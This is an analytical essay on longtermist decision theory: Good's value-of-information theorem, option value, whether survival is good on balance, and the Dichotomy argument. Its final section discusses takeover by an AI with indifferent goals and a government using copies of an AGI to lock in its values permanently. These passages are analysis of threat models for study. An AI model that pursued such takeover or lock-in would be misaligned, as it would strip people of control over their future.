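The forest example illustrates a general result. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision for someone who maximizes expected value. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea back to an unpublished note by the philosopher Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson and a 1954 book by the statistician Leonard Savage.

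Suppose an agent must choose an act *a* and can first make a free observation with possible results *e*₁, *e*₂ and so on. Write P(*e*ₖ) for the probability of a result and E[U(*a*) | *e*ₖ] for the expected value of an act given that result. Good's inequality is then:

Σₖ P(*e*ₖ) × maxₐ E[U(*a*) | *e*ₖ] ≥ maxₐ Σₖ P(*e*ₖ) × E[U(*a*) | *e*ₖ]

The left side is the average value when the agent sees the result before picking the best act for it. The right side is the expected value when the agent picks one act in advance. For the forest's second period, the left side is ½ × 200 + ½ × 100 = 150. The right side is 110, the expected value of keeping the forest whatever happens. The difference is 40, as before.

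In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow explain the proof with a tax analogy. Suppose a government wants to maximize the nation's total income. If it gives each state the tax system that is best for that state, the total will be at least as high as under any uniform national system, because no state does worse. Likewise, an agent who chooses the best act for each result does at least as well in expectation as one who fixes a single act for all of them, and strictly better if some possible result would change which act is best. A particular piece of evidence can still mislead, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent will actually do better.

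The theorem has several assumptions:

- The information is free, which excludes costs in time and lost opportunities as well as money.
- Making the observation does not affect the events on which the success of the acts depends.
- The agent maximizes expected value and updates by conditionalization, meaning that the new probability of a claim equals its old probability given the evidence.
- The observation reveals exactly which one of several mutually exclusive results has occurred.

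Each assumption matters. To show why the last one does, Ahmed and Salow imagine a clock with one hand and 60 unmarked positions, which a viewer can read only to within one position either way. When the hand points to an odd number, two of the three positions the viewer can't rule out are even, so a glance makes "even" look likely. If a bet on either odd or even costs 60 cents and pays a dollar, anyone who looks will buy the losing bet, while anyone who doesn't will buy neither.

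The theorem also requires sharp probabilities, which few people have for exotic hypotheses. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that it does not extend to agents with imprecise beliefs, on the plausible decision theories for such agents. However, *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) considers agents who judge a policy by the lowest expected value their beliefs allow, and shows that free information can make them worse off by that measure only if they have to act on it.

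Good's theorem also concerns what an agent learns about the world, whereas the convergence claim depends on people also learning about value. London and Mohseni (2025) prove a similar result for values in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*. In their example, an arborist and a baker want the same rare orange. On reflection, the arborist realizes he wants it for the seeds and the baker realizes she wants it for the rind, so both can get what they want. They prove that, under broad conditions, pausing to refine one's values in this way has positive expected value. One condition is that people do not expect reflection to make an option look better or worse, on average, than it does now.

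This partly supports Bostrom's 2013 advice to people who are unsure of their ultimate aims. In both theorems, the same agent learns and acts, and it keeps its basic commitments. But a mature civilization would consist of other people. They might understand a hypothesis perfectly and use it for ends that we would find appalling, and we could not stop them. When we compare preserving options with betting now, we therefore have to include the chance that our successors will misuse what they know.

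### A simple model

The following model is this report's own and is deliberately crude. Suppose an exotic hypothesis H has credence *h* and success under it would be worth *V*. A donor can spend a fixed sum in one of two ways.

Preserving options raises the probability of a mature civilization by δ. If H is true, this civilization uses the opportunity well with probability *w*, which yields *V*, and badly with probability *b*, which yields −*V*. Otherwise it gets nothing from H. If H is true, a direct bet raises the probability of *V* by *d*, after subtracting any chance that the bet backfires.

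The expected value of preserving is *h* × *V* × δ × (*w* − *b*), and that of the direct bet is *h* × *V* × *d*. Preserving therefore wins when

δ(*w* − *b*) > *d*.

Both *h* and *V* have cancelled, just as the value of the new universe did in the comparison between a physics grant and preventing nuclear war. The convergence claim still needs a view on the other four quantities, which describe what would happen if H were true, even though the cancellation can make it seem to need no view on which hypothesis is true. Someone with a 1% credence in baby universes has to ask how well a mature civilization would do in a world where people can make them.

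Suppose the money would raise the chance of a mature civilization by one in a million (δ = 10⁻⁶), and such a civilization would have a 10% chance of using H well (*w* = 0.1) and no chance of misusing it (*b* = 0). Preserving then adds 10⁻⁷ to the chance of success. If a direct bet adds 10⁻⁹, preserving is a hundred times better. The table shows what happens as misuse becomes more likely.

| Chance of misuse, *b* | Net gain from preserving, δ(*w* − *b*) | Compared with a direct bet of *d* = 10⁻⁹ |
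|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10⁻⁷ | 100 times as good |
| 0.05 | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 50 times as good |
| 0.09 | 10⁻⁸ | 10 times as good |
| 0.099 | 10⁻⁹ | Equally good |
| 0.12 | −2 × 10⁻⁸ | Harmful |

Preserving options keeps a large lead until misuse is nearly as likely as good use, and then loses it quickly. In the last row, it is worse than spending nothing. The result also depends on assuming that misuse is exactly as bad as success is good. If misuse were ten times as bad, a 1% chance of it would cancel the whole benefit.

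Even where the calculation shows survival spending doing harm, it doesn't justify welcoming extinction. It covers only one hypothesis, and it treats *w* and *b* as fixed, although the convergence claim also recommends growing wiser. Suppose a mature civilization has a 50% chance of arising anyway, and the same money could raise its chance of using H well by one in a million. That would add 5 × 10⁻⁷ to the chance of success, five times what the survival spending adds in the first row. It would also do good at *b* = 0.12, where only saving the civilization does harm. If misuse is a serious possibility, improving the judgement of whoever survives may be the more valuable part of what the claim recommends.

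All these figures describe what the next sum of money would achieve. Returns usually diminish, so the first grant to a neglected project may do more than the thousandth grant to a popular one. Someone who thinks most money is better spent on preserving options can therefore make a few direct bets without contradiction.

### When the hypotheses disagree

With several hypotheses, each needs its own values for δ, *w*, *b* and *d*, because a civilization might be very good at building computers but very bad at theology. If the hypotheses' payoffs can be added up, the total value of preserving is the sum of *h* × *V* × δ(*w* − *b*) over all the hypotheses, and the total value of a direct bet is the sum of *h* × *V* × *d*.

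If δ(*w* − *b*) exceeds *d* for every hypothesis, each term in the sum for preserving is larger than the matching term in the sum for the bet. Preserving is then better whatever the credences and payoffs are. In this strongest form of the convergence claim, people who disagree completely about religion and cosmology can still agree on what to do.

Credences and payoffs matter again if even one hypothesis fails the test. In the following example, preserving options does better under hypothesis A, and the direct bet does better under hypothesis B.

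| | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B |
|---|---|---|
| Credence, *h* | 10% | 1% |
| Payoff, *V* | 1 | 1,000 |
| Gain from preserving, δ(*w* − *b*) | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Gain from a direct bet on that hypothesis, *d* | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁸ |

Preserving is worth 0.1 × 1 × 10⁻⁷ under A plus 0.01 × 1,000 × 10⁻¹⁰ under B, which comes to 1.1 × 10⁻⁸. A bet on B is worth 0.01 × 1,000 × 10⁻⁸, or 10⁻⁷, about nine times as much. The bet wins even though B is less likely than A, because 1,000 times as much value is at stake if B is true. If the value at stake under B were only 1, as under A, preserving would win by a factor of about a hundred. A defender of the convergence claim therefore has to show both that most hypotheses favor preserving and that the exceptions contribute little expected value.

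### Infinite payoffs

When *V* is infinite, preserving and betting have the same expected value in standard arithmetic, so only their probabilities can distinguish them. Bostrom's extended decision rule compares options by the chance of infinite good minus the chance of infinite bad. Preserving raises that difference by *h* × δ(*w* − *b*) and a direct bet raises it by *h* × *d*, so for a single hypothesis, the condition for preserving to beat betting is the same as before.

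For several hypotheses, the rule can favor a different option from the finite calculation. If A and B both promise infinite good, B's payoff no longer counts for a thousand times as much as A's. Preserving options adds about 0.1 × 10⁻⁷ = 10⁻⁸ to the chance of infinite good, while a bet on B adds 0.01 × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁻¹⁰, so preserving is now ahead by a factor of a hundred.

Bostrom adds that the rule could be extended to infinities of different sizes, with larger ones taking absolute priority and smaller ones only breaking ties. If B involved a larger infinity than A, a fanatic would decide based on B alone. The bet would win again, even if the credence in B fell from 1% to one in a trillion. So for someone who ranks infinities this way, a single hypothesis at the top of the ranking can defeat the convergence claim, however unlikely.

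### How the condition can fail

Betting now is better than preserving options in the simplest case, when the opportunity has a deadline. If it closes before a mature civilization arises, *w* is zero for that hypothesis, and a direct bet with any positive chance of success is better. An example would be a reward that simulators offered only to our generation.

Early action might also produce more value than the same action later, for instance by starting something that keeps growing. If success now is worth *g* times as much as success later, the payoffs no longer cancel, and preserving options is better only when δ(*w* − *b*) > *g* × *d*. In the first numerical example, betting now would be better if *g* were above 100.

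Misuse raises *b*, and the condition fails once *b* gets close to *w*, which could happen if a civilization became powerful without becoming wise.

Learning itself may do harm. Good's theorem doesn't apply if gathering information changes the outcome. On some theories of acausal influence, an agent that learns too much before choosing loses influence. Surviving would still be worthwhile on such a theory, but growing wiser before acting might lower *w*.

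Finally, some payoffs may arrive whatever we do. If new quantum branches form at the same rate regardless of our choices, then preserving and betting both add nothing, so δ(*w* − *b*) and *d* are both zero. Such a hypothesis supports neither preserving options nor a direct bet, however much value it implies.

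## Would a surviving civilization use its options well?

A civilization that survives keeps its capacity to do harm. Defenders of the convergence claim can answer that survival is still the safer choice, because only survivors can change course later. That answer assumes that people in a bad future would notice how bad it was, want to change it and be able to.

### The objection from bad futures

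In *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Oswald-Drummond (2023) doubts this assumption. The inhabitants of a dystopia are very unlikely to have both the power and the motivation to reflect carefully and agree to end it, even if ending it would be best. If they had both, their world would probably not be a dystopia. For example, prisoners on a planet of labor camps want the camps closed, but the power to close them belongs to a tyrant who doesn't want to.

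Some invented numbers show how much difference this makes. Suppose a surviving civilization has a 60% chance of a future worth 100 and a 40% chance of a future worth −100. If nobody can change course, survival has an expected value of 20. If survivors could always recognize a bad future in time and end it without losing any value, the bad futures would be worth 0 and survival would be worth 60, so the option to stop would add 40. If they managed this in only one bad future out of twenty, the option would add only 2.

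Rozendal (2019), in *Uncertainty about the expected moral value of the long-term future*, a master's thesis in philosophy, directs the objection at Bostrom's 2013 advice to people who are unsure of their ultimate aims. An excerpt, *Extinction risk reduction has little option value*, reconstructs the advice as an argument:

1. We are profoundly uncertain about our ultimate aims.
2. If we are, there is great option value in preserving and improving our ability to recognize value and steer toward it.
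3. So there is great option value in preserving and improving that ability.
4. Preventing extinction preserves the ability, and ideally improves it.
5. So preventing extinction has great option value.

Rozendal rejects the second premise. An option is valuable when we are unsure whether we will need it, when we could not recover it once lost, and when somebody will be able to use it with better information. Human civilization roughly meets the first two conditions, but the third is doubtful. Rozendal shows this by sorting future civilizations by whether they could change course and whether they would want to if the outlook were bad.

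| | Would want to change a bad course | Would not want to |
|---|---|---|
| **Able to change course** | Has option value, but its future is probably good anyway | Could prevent the harm but lets it continue |
| **Unable to change course** | Sees the harm but can't prevent it | Neither sees a reason to act nor could act |

Only a civilization in the top left cell can use the option, and it is the least likely to need it. Rozendal allows for rare exceptions, such as a wise and powerful civilization that discovers good reasons to end itself. But keeping that option open is risky, because a small group might use it to destroy a civilization with a wonderful future.

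The objection seems to apply more to the fourth premise than to the second. People who are unsure of their aims would benefit greatly from being able to recognize value and steer toward it, but survival alone doesn't give them that ability. Bostrom asks for a wise humanity and not just a surviving one, so his advice can stand as long as nobody shortens it to "prevent extinction". A reader of Oswald-Drummond's post made a similar point, asking for a more specific title because the objection concerns extinction and not option value in general.

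In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz describe what a civilization would need in order to decide against settling space if settlement would do more harm than good. It would need better values than ours or a better understanding of what settlement would be like, and it would have to act on moral reasons despite strong economic incentives. It would also need enough coordination to stop every group from setting out. The civilization has to pass a threshold in all of these respects, so a little progress in each isn't enough. They expect most of the harm in the future to come from indifferent or malicious agents, who would make worse decisions than we would. In their model, the value of the future lies between −0.9 and 0.9 with 90% confidence, and the option not to settle adds 0.07. They call this small in their summary and "fairly moderate"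 in the detailed discussion.

Lukas Gloor, whom Oswald-Drummond quotes, agrees that the option protects people mainly in futures run by careful altruists, where they need it least. But he thinks it keeps some value, because even after long reflection there might still be harm to prevent, and discoveries in infinite ethics could change our descendants' view of which harms matter most.

The convergence claim relies on that last possibility. To obtain a vast good, a civilization must be able and motivated to pursue it, and such a civilization does have option value. So the objection leaves the chance of a great success intact but removes the protection against disaster, because the civilizations most likely to misuse an exotic opportunity are also the least likely to stop themselves.

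### Is survival good on balance?

Brauner and Grosse-Holz find little option value, but they still conclude that reducing extinction risk has positive expected value on most views that judge actions by their consequences. They also modeled human and animal welfare by projecting the present into space, but their conclusion does not rest on that model. The total was positive when they weighted each creature by its number of neurons and negative when they used the square root of that number, which gives small animals more influence.

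Brauner and Grosse-Holz's case relies more on what future agents will want. Those agents might share the values we would hold after careful reflection, care about things we consider neutral, or value exactly what we consider bad. The last is much less likely than the others, because very few of the ways to differ from us would make an agent our exact opposite. Even indifferent agents could do terrible harm as a side effect, for instance to sentient digital minds they use as tools. But an agent who deliberately designs minds to be happy should produce far more welfare than an indifferent agent would accidentally produce harm with the same resources. Brauner and Grosse-Holz therefore expect the good done by a modest amount of altruism to outweigh the harm done by a great deal of indifference.

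They add that if humanity went extinct, another species, extraterrestrials or an uncontrolled AI might settle the same region, probably with values further from ours. Preventing extinction also often means preventing smaller catastrophes and promoting international cooperation, which would improve the future in other ways.

A later critic disputes nearly every step. Cultures that want to spread life will tend to outgrow those that don't, so even well-meaning descendants may increase suffering by spreading life. Many people also think a good life requires several things together, such as freedom, knowledge and friendship, whereas intense pain is bad on its own. If so, an imperfect future can easily contain a lot of what is bad and little of what is good. Someone who thinks human settlement would be bad should welcome our survival as a way to keep out rival settlers only if the rivals would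 be bad enough to make up for the chance that they never come. If that chance is three in four, their settlement would have to be more than four times as bad as ours.

The critic also shows how sensitive the estimates are to their assumptions. Brauner and Grosse-Holz assumed that future agents would devote 40 times as many resources to altruistic aims as to aims opposed to them. On this assumption, our descendants would relieve more suffering elsewhere in the universe than they caused. The critic thinks no ratio above 10 can be justified, and a ratio of 10 reverses the result. *Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction*, written by a team that had committed in advance to the critical side, adds that extinction may be the lesser evil given how bad the future could be.

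Brauner conceded part of the case in his replies to other readers. He wrote that he had never given much weight to the argument about future preferences, and had relied more on the chance that the universe already contains suffering our descendants could relieve, the lasting damage from catastrophes that fall short of extinction, and the danger from other civilizations. He was also more confident that reducing extinction risk does good than that it is the best thing to work on. One reader pointed out that the effects of people's indifference to chickens have not been random, since it has led to severe confinement, disease and breeding that causes chronic pain. Brauner answered that the right comparison is with the animals or minds never existing, and that their lives might still be good overall.

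The chicken example considerably weakens the optimistic case because it is one of the few large-scale cases we have of powerful beings using weaker ones as tools, but it doesn't show that survival is bad. The critic opposes any attempt to make extinction more likely, because that would betray cooperation with people who hold other values, could cause catastrophes short of extinction, and would ignore the chance that the critic's own moral view is mistaken. The critic instead recommends working on how good life will be if humanity survives.

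### Laboratory universes and infinite suffering

These estimates concern a civilization that spreads through the reachable part of one universe. If it could also make new universes, its mistakes could be infinitely large, and some of the reasons for optimism would no longer apply.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect deliberately created happiness to outweigh accidental harm. But the makers of a laboratory universe would have no contact with it, so they could not design happy minds inside it or look after them. Any life there would probably have to evolve, and Brauner and Grosse-Holz suspect evolution makes suffering more intense than pleasure. The new universe's value would then depend on the average welfare of evolved creatures, and Brauner and Grosse-Holz's estimate of that average was positive or negative depending on how they weighted neurons.

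Our descendants also could not correct a mistake in a universe they had made. If they spread wild animals to a barren planet and later regretted it, they could return to help the animals, but they could not relieve suffering inside a universe they had created.

A wise majority might not prevent the mistake, because if a single laboratory could create a universe, everyone would have to refrain. Suppose a peaceful civilization contained 1,000 independent groups equipped to do this, and each had a 0.1% chance of doing it recklessly. The chance that at least one group did so would be about 63%.

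Whether a new universe would be a success or a disaster also depends on how much suffering counts. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) gives a personal estimate that bads such as suffering deserve roughly four to ten times as much weight as goods such as happiness. Suppose a new universe would contain an endless stream of happiness worth 5ω, in Ord's hyperreal notation, and an endless stream of suffering worth −ω before weighting. The universe is worth 5ω − 4ω = ω if suffering gets a weight of four, but 5ω − 10ω = −5ω if it gets a weight of ten. Two people within MacAskill's range could therefore disagree about whether creating the universe was infinitely good or infinitely bad.

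Stronger views give preventing extreme suffering absolute priority, so that no amount of happiness can make up for it. Simply adding up welfare implies that for any world of blissful people, there is a better world with enormous numbers of people in torment, as long as it also has enough people whose lives are barely worth living. Many people find this conclusion intolerable, which is one motivation for the stronger views. A universe full of evolved life could easily resemble the world with torment. On these views, creating such a universe is always wrong, so a mature civilization has no good way to use its power to do so. People who hold these views have a reason to support strict controls on the technology, or to help build a culture that would never want it.

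People who weigh happiness and suffering equally may also hesitate to favor survival. *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* considers decision theories that give the worst possible outcomes more weight than expected value theory does. It argues that such theories sometimes favor extinction over survival, even when combined with a standard theory of value. The possibility of infinite suffering makes the worst outcomes worse, so it can only strengthen that result. Bostrom's extended decision rule, by contrast, ignores worlds with infinite amounts of both good and bad. This is the least plausible view considered here, because it would treat an infinite population mostly happy and one mostly in agony as equally irrelevant.

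### Surviving and flourishing

Even if infinite harm never occurs, a civilization can survive and achieve very little of what it could have. MacAskill separates Surviving, the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, from Flourishing, the expected value of the future if we do avoid that loss, as a percentage of the best future we could feasibly reach.

He illustrates the difference with numbers close to his own views. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, but would then get a future only 10% as good as it could be. Guaranteeing survival would raise the expected value of the future from 8% to 10% of the best feasible value. Guaranteeing that any surviving civilization achieved the best feasible future would raise it from 8% to 80%, a gain 36 times as large. Raising the quality of surviving futures from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as guaranteeing survival.

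| Chance of survival | Value of the future if we survive | How much more there is to gain from Flourishing |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 36 times |
| 95% | 5% | 361 times |
| 99% | 1% | 9,801 times |

MacAskill adds that a world that only just avoids extinction is probably badly coordinated, so the futures we save may be worse than average. Flourishing is also more neglected than survival, because nearly everyone already has selfish reasons to avoid dying in a catastrophe. A society could be wonderful by today's standards and still fall far short of its potential, and few people would notice.

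The table compares complete solutions, which no one can fund, so where to spend the next dollar depends on how much it would raise each quantity. With MacAskill's first set of numbers, one percentage point of Flourishing is worth eight times as much as one percentage point of Surviving. Survival work is therefore the better use of money if a dollar raises Surviving by more than eight times as many points as it would raise Flourishing. MacAskill thinks Flourishing is probably harder to influence and considers this the strongest argument against his position, so he concludes only that the two deserve roughly comparable priority. A participant in *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* recalls that work on AI takeover and engineered pathogens also looked intractable a decade earlier, before research, scientific progress and new organizations gave people something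 useful to do.

MacAskill thinks we have almost no idea what the best futures would look like and that committing to one now would be a great mistake. He proposes aiming instead for "viatopia", a state from which society could guide itself to a near-best future, whatever that turned out to be. Existential risk would probably be very low in such a state, many futures would still be possible, different moral outlooks would thrive, and people would make major decisions thoughtfully. This proposal is very close to the convergence claim's recommendation but puts much more emphasis on growing wise.

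### Are futures either excellent or nearly worthless?

MacAskill's comparison assumes that surviving futures differ greatly in value and that we can affect which one we get. The opposite assumption would justify maxipok, Bostrom's rule of maximizing the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk* calls this opposite assumption Dichotomy: the future will almost certainly either have little value or reach some very high value, whatever we do.

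The paper makes this precise by dividing the benefit of any action into two parts. Let P₀ be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe if we do nothing special, and K₀ the expected value of the future if we avoid it. The action changes these to P₁ and K₁. If we count catastrophe as zero, the benefit of the action is:

(P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀)

The first term is the benefit from making catastrophe less likely, and the second is the benefit from making surviving futures better. Under Dichotomy, the second term is always close to zero.

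The paper uses a hypothetical world government to show the danger of ignoring the second term. In its example, terrorists with biological weapons have a 1% chance of killing everyone this century, and a strong world government would reduce that chance to zero. But the government would also entrench authoritarian control and reduce moral diversity, making civilization permanently 5% less valuable. If the future would otherwise be worth 100, the first term is 0.01 × 100 = 1 and the second is 1 × (95 − 100) = −5. Maxipok would therefore recommend the government even though it lowers expected value by 4.

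The paper considers three arguments for Dichotomy. Bostrom suggested that many sufficiently good civilizations would gradually approach the best possible path. The paper's counterexample is an immortal dictator, who might discover what is valuable and not care, or might avoid learning it in order to keep the same goals. Another argument is that very rich people run out of selfish uses for money and spend the rest on doing good. But some selfish desires, such as the desire to live as long as possible, have no natural limit. People also make moral mistakes and might spend their fortunes on endless temples to a favorite god.

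A second argument is that value has a low upper limit. If 100 billion happy and free people lived on a restored Earth and beyond, few of us would accept a 99.9% risk of extinction for a small chance of something even better, so perhaps that society is already close to the limit. It's harder to believe that badness has a limit, since a hell with ten times as many victims seems about ten times as bad. About 10²² star systems are within reach. If goodness has a low limit and badness has none, even a chance of roughly 1 in 10²² that someone fills them all with suffering would make the expected value of survival negative, so this view is a poor basis for preventing extinction at all costs.

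According to the third argument, the best use of resources is vastly better than almost any other likely use, so a future that misses it is nearly worthless by comparison. The paper takes no position because the evidence is mixed. In one survey, more than half the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But perceived brightness and loudness rise much more slowly than the physical stimulus, and the same may be true of pleasure. Most people would also prefer ten years as good as their best moments to a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best experience possible.

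Even if one of these arguments succeeds, future groups with different values might divide up space. If those who wanted the best use of resources controlled 30% of it, the future might achieve about 30% of its potential, and slightly increasing their share would slightly improve the result without preventing any catastrophe.

The other objection is that we are uncertain whether Dichotomy is true. If we give some credence to futures with two levels of value and some to futures with many, our overall expectation includes many levels. A defender can reply that the two-level theories should dominate because much more is at stake if they are true. The paper answers that this reasoning would keep favoring more extreme theories. Unless our credence fell as fast as the ratio rose, a theory on which the best use of resources is 1,000 times better than the rest would be outweighed by one on which it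 is 100,000 times better, and that theory by one on which it is ten billion times better. Expected value would then have no finite limit.

### Would an exotic source of value restore Dichotomy?

An infinite payoff doesn't satisfy the paper's definition of Dichotomy, although it looks like an extreme case of the third argument because every future without it is worth nothing by comparison. The definition requires a substantial probability of each of the two levels, and the high level is very improbable on a hypothesis such as endless computation.

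A fanatic can ignore that problem, but must now count more outcomes as failures. A happy civilization that fills the galaxy but never investigates infinite value belongs on the lower level with extinction, and that outcome is itself an existential catastrophe. The fanatic still has a reason to prevent existential catastrophe, but survival is only one fairly undemanding part of doing so.

Exotic value helps answer the objection about divided resources. If one galaxy is enough to produce an infinite good, as Carlsmith suggests it might be, a group with 1% of space could achieve as much as one with all of it. But another group with 1% could produce infinite suffering. The future then has at least three possible levels of value instead of two, and preventing the worst may be more urgent than avoiding extinction. Anyone who distinguishes between infinite sizes, as Ord does, also has to accept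 differences of degree, since a future worth 2ω is better than one worth ω.

The objection from uncertainty is as strong as before. The exotic hypotheses settle the matter only if we follow the theory with the highest stakes even when it is very unlikely, and the paper rejects that reasoning. Exotic value therefore restores something like Dichotomy only for people who are already fanatics, and it gives them more reason to care about wisdom than about survival alone.

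### When survival and wisdom compete

Many projects both reduce the risk of extinction and improve the future if we survive. Peter Wildeford objected in *Discussion Thread*, part of a March 2025 online debate about which of these goals to prioritize, that the two are less distinct than people think. Much work on global catastrophes, he argued, addresses many threats besides extinction. A treaty that prevents a nuclear war also protects the universities, courts and habits of cooperation that a wiser civilization would need.

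Other projects promote only survival or only wise choices afterward, and money spent on one can't be spent on the other. An underground refuge might allow a few thousand people to outlive a pandemic without making their descendants any more thoughtful. Research on moral philosophy could help a surviving civilization judge whether to create universes, but it would do almost nothing to stop a pandemic.

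Sometimes the two aims conflict. If the world government in the earlier example removes a 1% risk of extinction but lowers survivors' chance of using an exotic opportunity well by more than about 1% of its previous level, the overall chance of using one well falls. A government that suppresses moral disagreement could easily lower survivors' chance by more than that, because people often discover their mistakes by arguing with those who disagree.

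How to divide a budget between improving survivors' wisdom and improving the odds of survival depends largely on how wise survivors would be without the extra spending. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and survivors have a 10% chance of using an exotic opportunity well and no risk of misusing it. Applying MacAskill's arithmetic, raising the chance of good use by one percentage point is then worth as much as raising the chance of survival by eight points. If the chance of good use is only 1%, the same increase is worth eighty points of survival.

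## Which AI outcomes would close the options for good?

Advanced AI could determine within decades whether humanity survives and how wisely the survivors choose, so it is the main test of the advice to keep options open. It is also the most likely means of ever acting on an exotic hypothesis. Dai's plan for reaching richer universes, for example, leaves the work to a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any person. Humanity could lose whatever exotic value exists by building such a system badly or by never building it.

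| Outcome | Who decides afterward | What happens to exotic value | Could anyone reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI with indifferent goals takes control | The AI | The AI has the means to create it but no reason to | Almost certainly not |
| A human group locks in its values through AI | The group, or the AI that enforces its rules | It depends on whether the group's values leave room for inquiry | Only if the rules allow it |
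| AI serves its users faithfully but shares their philosophical errors | People, with AI advice | People may miss it, or cause harm in pursuing it | Perhaps, but nobody may see the need |
| Humanity permanently refuses advanced technology | People | Humanity gives up every hypothesis that needs a mature civilization | Yes, unless someone enforces the refusal or humanity dies out first |

### An AI with indifferent goals takes control

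An AI takeover would not necessarily end civilization. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill points out that an AI that disempowered or killed humanity would probably build a growing civilization of its own. People who object to a takeover must therefore think the AI's civilization would be worse than ours. *Beyond Existential Risk* considers someone who thinks only the survival of human-originating civilization has lasting effects. This person would have no reason to work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI pursue the goals its makers intend, because an AI civilization also originates with humans.

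If new universes or endless computers are possible, a civilization run by AI would be at least as able to make them as ours. But an AI whose goals had nothing to do with anyone's welfare would use them for its own purposes, and any happiness or suffering would be a side effect. "Preserve civilization" is therefore poor advice about AI unless it specifies whose civilization to preserve, or how wise that civilization must be.

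A takeover may even close more options than extinction would. MacAskill thinks that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, another species would more likely than not build a civilization before the Earth became uninhabitable. If none did, he puts the chance that aliens eventually settle our part of the cosmos at around 50%. If both chances are 50%, the chance that somebody replaces us is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 75%. If the replacements were as likely as we are to use an exotic opportunity well, extinction would lose only a quarter as much expected value as it first seems to. An AI that had already spread through the region could keep any replacements out, so if it were indifferent, nearly all the value would be lost. Nobody knows how wise another species would be, but this is some reason to worry more about a takeover than about an equally likely pandemic that killed only humans.

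### A group of people locks in its values

Advanced AI could remove each of the obstacles that have made rulers lose control of the future. Rulers die, cannot choose their successors' values, and face inventions and enemies they did not foresee. The usual objection to worries about lock-in is that nothing in history has lasted, since empires fall, religions split and children disagree with their parents. MacAskill answers that an unpredictable process can still settle permanently, as a roulette ball always ends up in one slot.

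He draws on "AGI and Lock-in", in which Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman examine how artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can, might stabilize a society. They call a feature of society locked in at a certain time if people were notably unsure of its long-run outcome beforehand and far fewer outcomes remain likely afterward. A society can therefore keep changing after a lock-in. If one country came to dominate the world, its government might change many times, but its early dominance could shape everything that followed.

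Suppose a government that dominates the world wants its constitution to last forever. It could take four steps:

1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as a goal.
2. It gives the AGI the power to enforce the constitution, for example by making every military and police robot obey it and by preventing anyone from building robots that would not.
3. It stores copies of the AGI in many places, so that no accident or attack can destroy them all.
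4. It reloads the original from time to time to check that later versions, which change as they learn, still have the same goal.

Human institutions have no equivalent of the fourth step. American judges argue about what the framers of their constitution meant, but this government could ask the original interpreter. Two rival countries could use the same method to bind each other to a permanent treaty if each could verify what the other's AI systems would do.

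Other technologies could have similar effects. If Stalin had been able to upload his mind to a computer, he could have lived indefinitely and staffed the government, police and army with copies of himself. A regime that designs its citizens, digital or biological, can give them values that make rebellion unthinkable, and would then hardly need surveillance. Even free people might lock in their own views. A zealot could edit his own mind so that no evidence would ever change his beliefs, and social pressure might push many others to fix their moral opinions in the same way.

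Outside shocks would also become rarer. A civilization that had made every important discovery would face no disruptive inventions, and a world government would have no foreign enemies. Even without a world government, star systems may be so much easier to defend than to attack that whoever settles them first can keep them forever. MacAskill estimates that minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output could send small spacecraft at nearly the speed of light to every star system in the galaxy and every reachable galaxy.

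The process can start before any of this technology exists. Leaders who can hold power for ten years might use that time to secure another twenty, and use those twenty to secure forty more. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity" and thinks people may already be able to achieve it. *Beyond Existential Risk* judges lock-in this century to be at least as likely as extinction. That estimate is informal and concerns technology that does not yet exist, but lock-in doesn't require unusual motives, since people with power have nearly always tried to keep it.

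The effect on exotic value depends on what the group locks in. A constitution that protected free inquiry forever might be the best outcome for exotic value, while one that enforced a religion's account of the cosmos might rule out every other hypothesis. The argument for stability relies partly on a civilization running out of discoveries, but several exotic hypotheses require undiscovered physics. If such physics exists, it could still upset a regime that thought it had learned everything. A regime could reduce that risk by banning the research, but then it would never learn what it had given up.

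Well-meaning people will also be tempted to lock in their values. As MacAskill notes, leaving the future open can look reckless to anyone who fears that fascists might win. People who try to keep options open must either accept that risk or find a way to exclude the worst futures without also excluding better ones that they would not recognize as better.

### AI serves its users and shares their mistakes

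Options can close without anyone seizing power. AI might do exactly what people ask while they ask for the wrong things, which is the kind of unnoticed failure Dai fears in *Beyond Astronomical Waste*.

The simulation hypothesis shows how much we could get wrong. Dai lists several ways out of a simulation. We could exploit a flaw in the computer that runs it, exploit a flaw in the simulators' psychology, rely on their altruism, or be released because they want someone to talk to. Even if we stayed, our decisions could affect a richer universe if beings there wanted to know what we would decide. To choose among these routes, we would have to judge whether it is right to manipulate the simulators, what an alien world is worth and whether the attempt is wise at all, and no experiment can answer those questions.

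A civilization trying to influence other universes would get no feedback on its mistakes, and an example with invented numbers shows why that matters. Suppose its strategy depends on five separate philosophical judgements, and it has an 80% chance of getting each one right. Its chance of getting all five right is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If experience exposed nine out of ten mistakes in time to correct them, each judgement would end up right 98% of the time, and the chance of getting all five right would rise to about 90%.

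Dai therefore wants AI whose philosophical competence grows with its other abilities, so that it helps correct its users' philosophical errors instead of merely deferring to them. A critic replied that deference need not preserve those errors, because the people an AI defers to could still study, deliberate, change themselves, or build a better philosopher and put it in charge. Dai doubts that most people would take these steps if their first advanced AI were brilliant at nearly everything else but left philosophy to them. With its help, they might argue themselves into values they could not recover from, or stop at a level of understanding that seems adequate for this universe but is too low for influencing larger ones.

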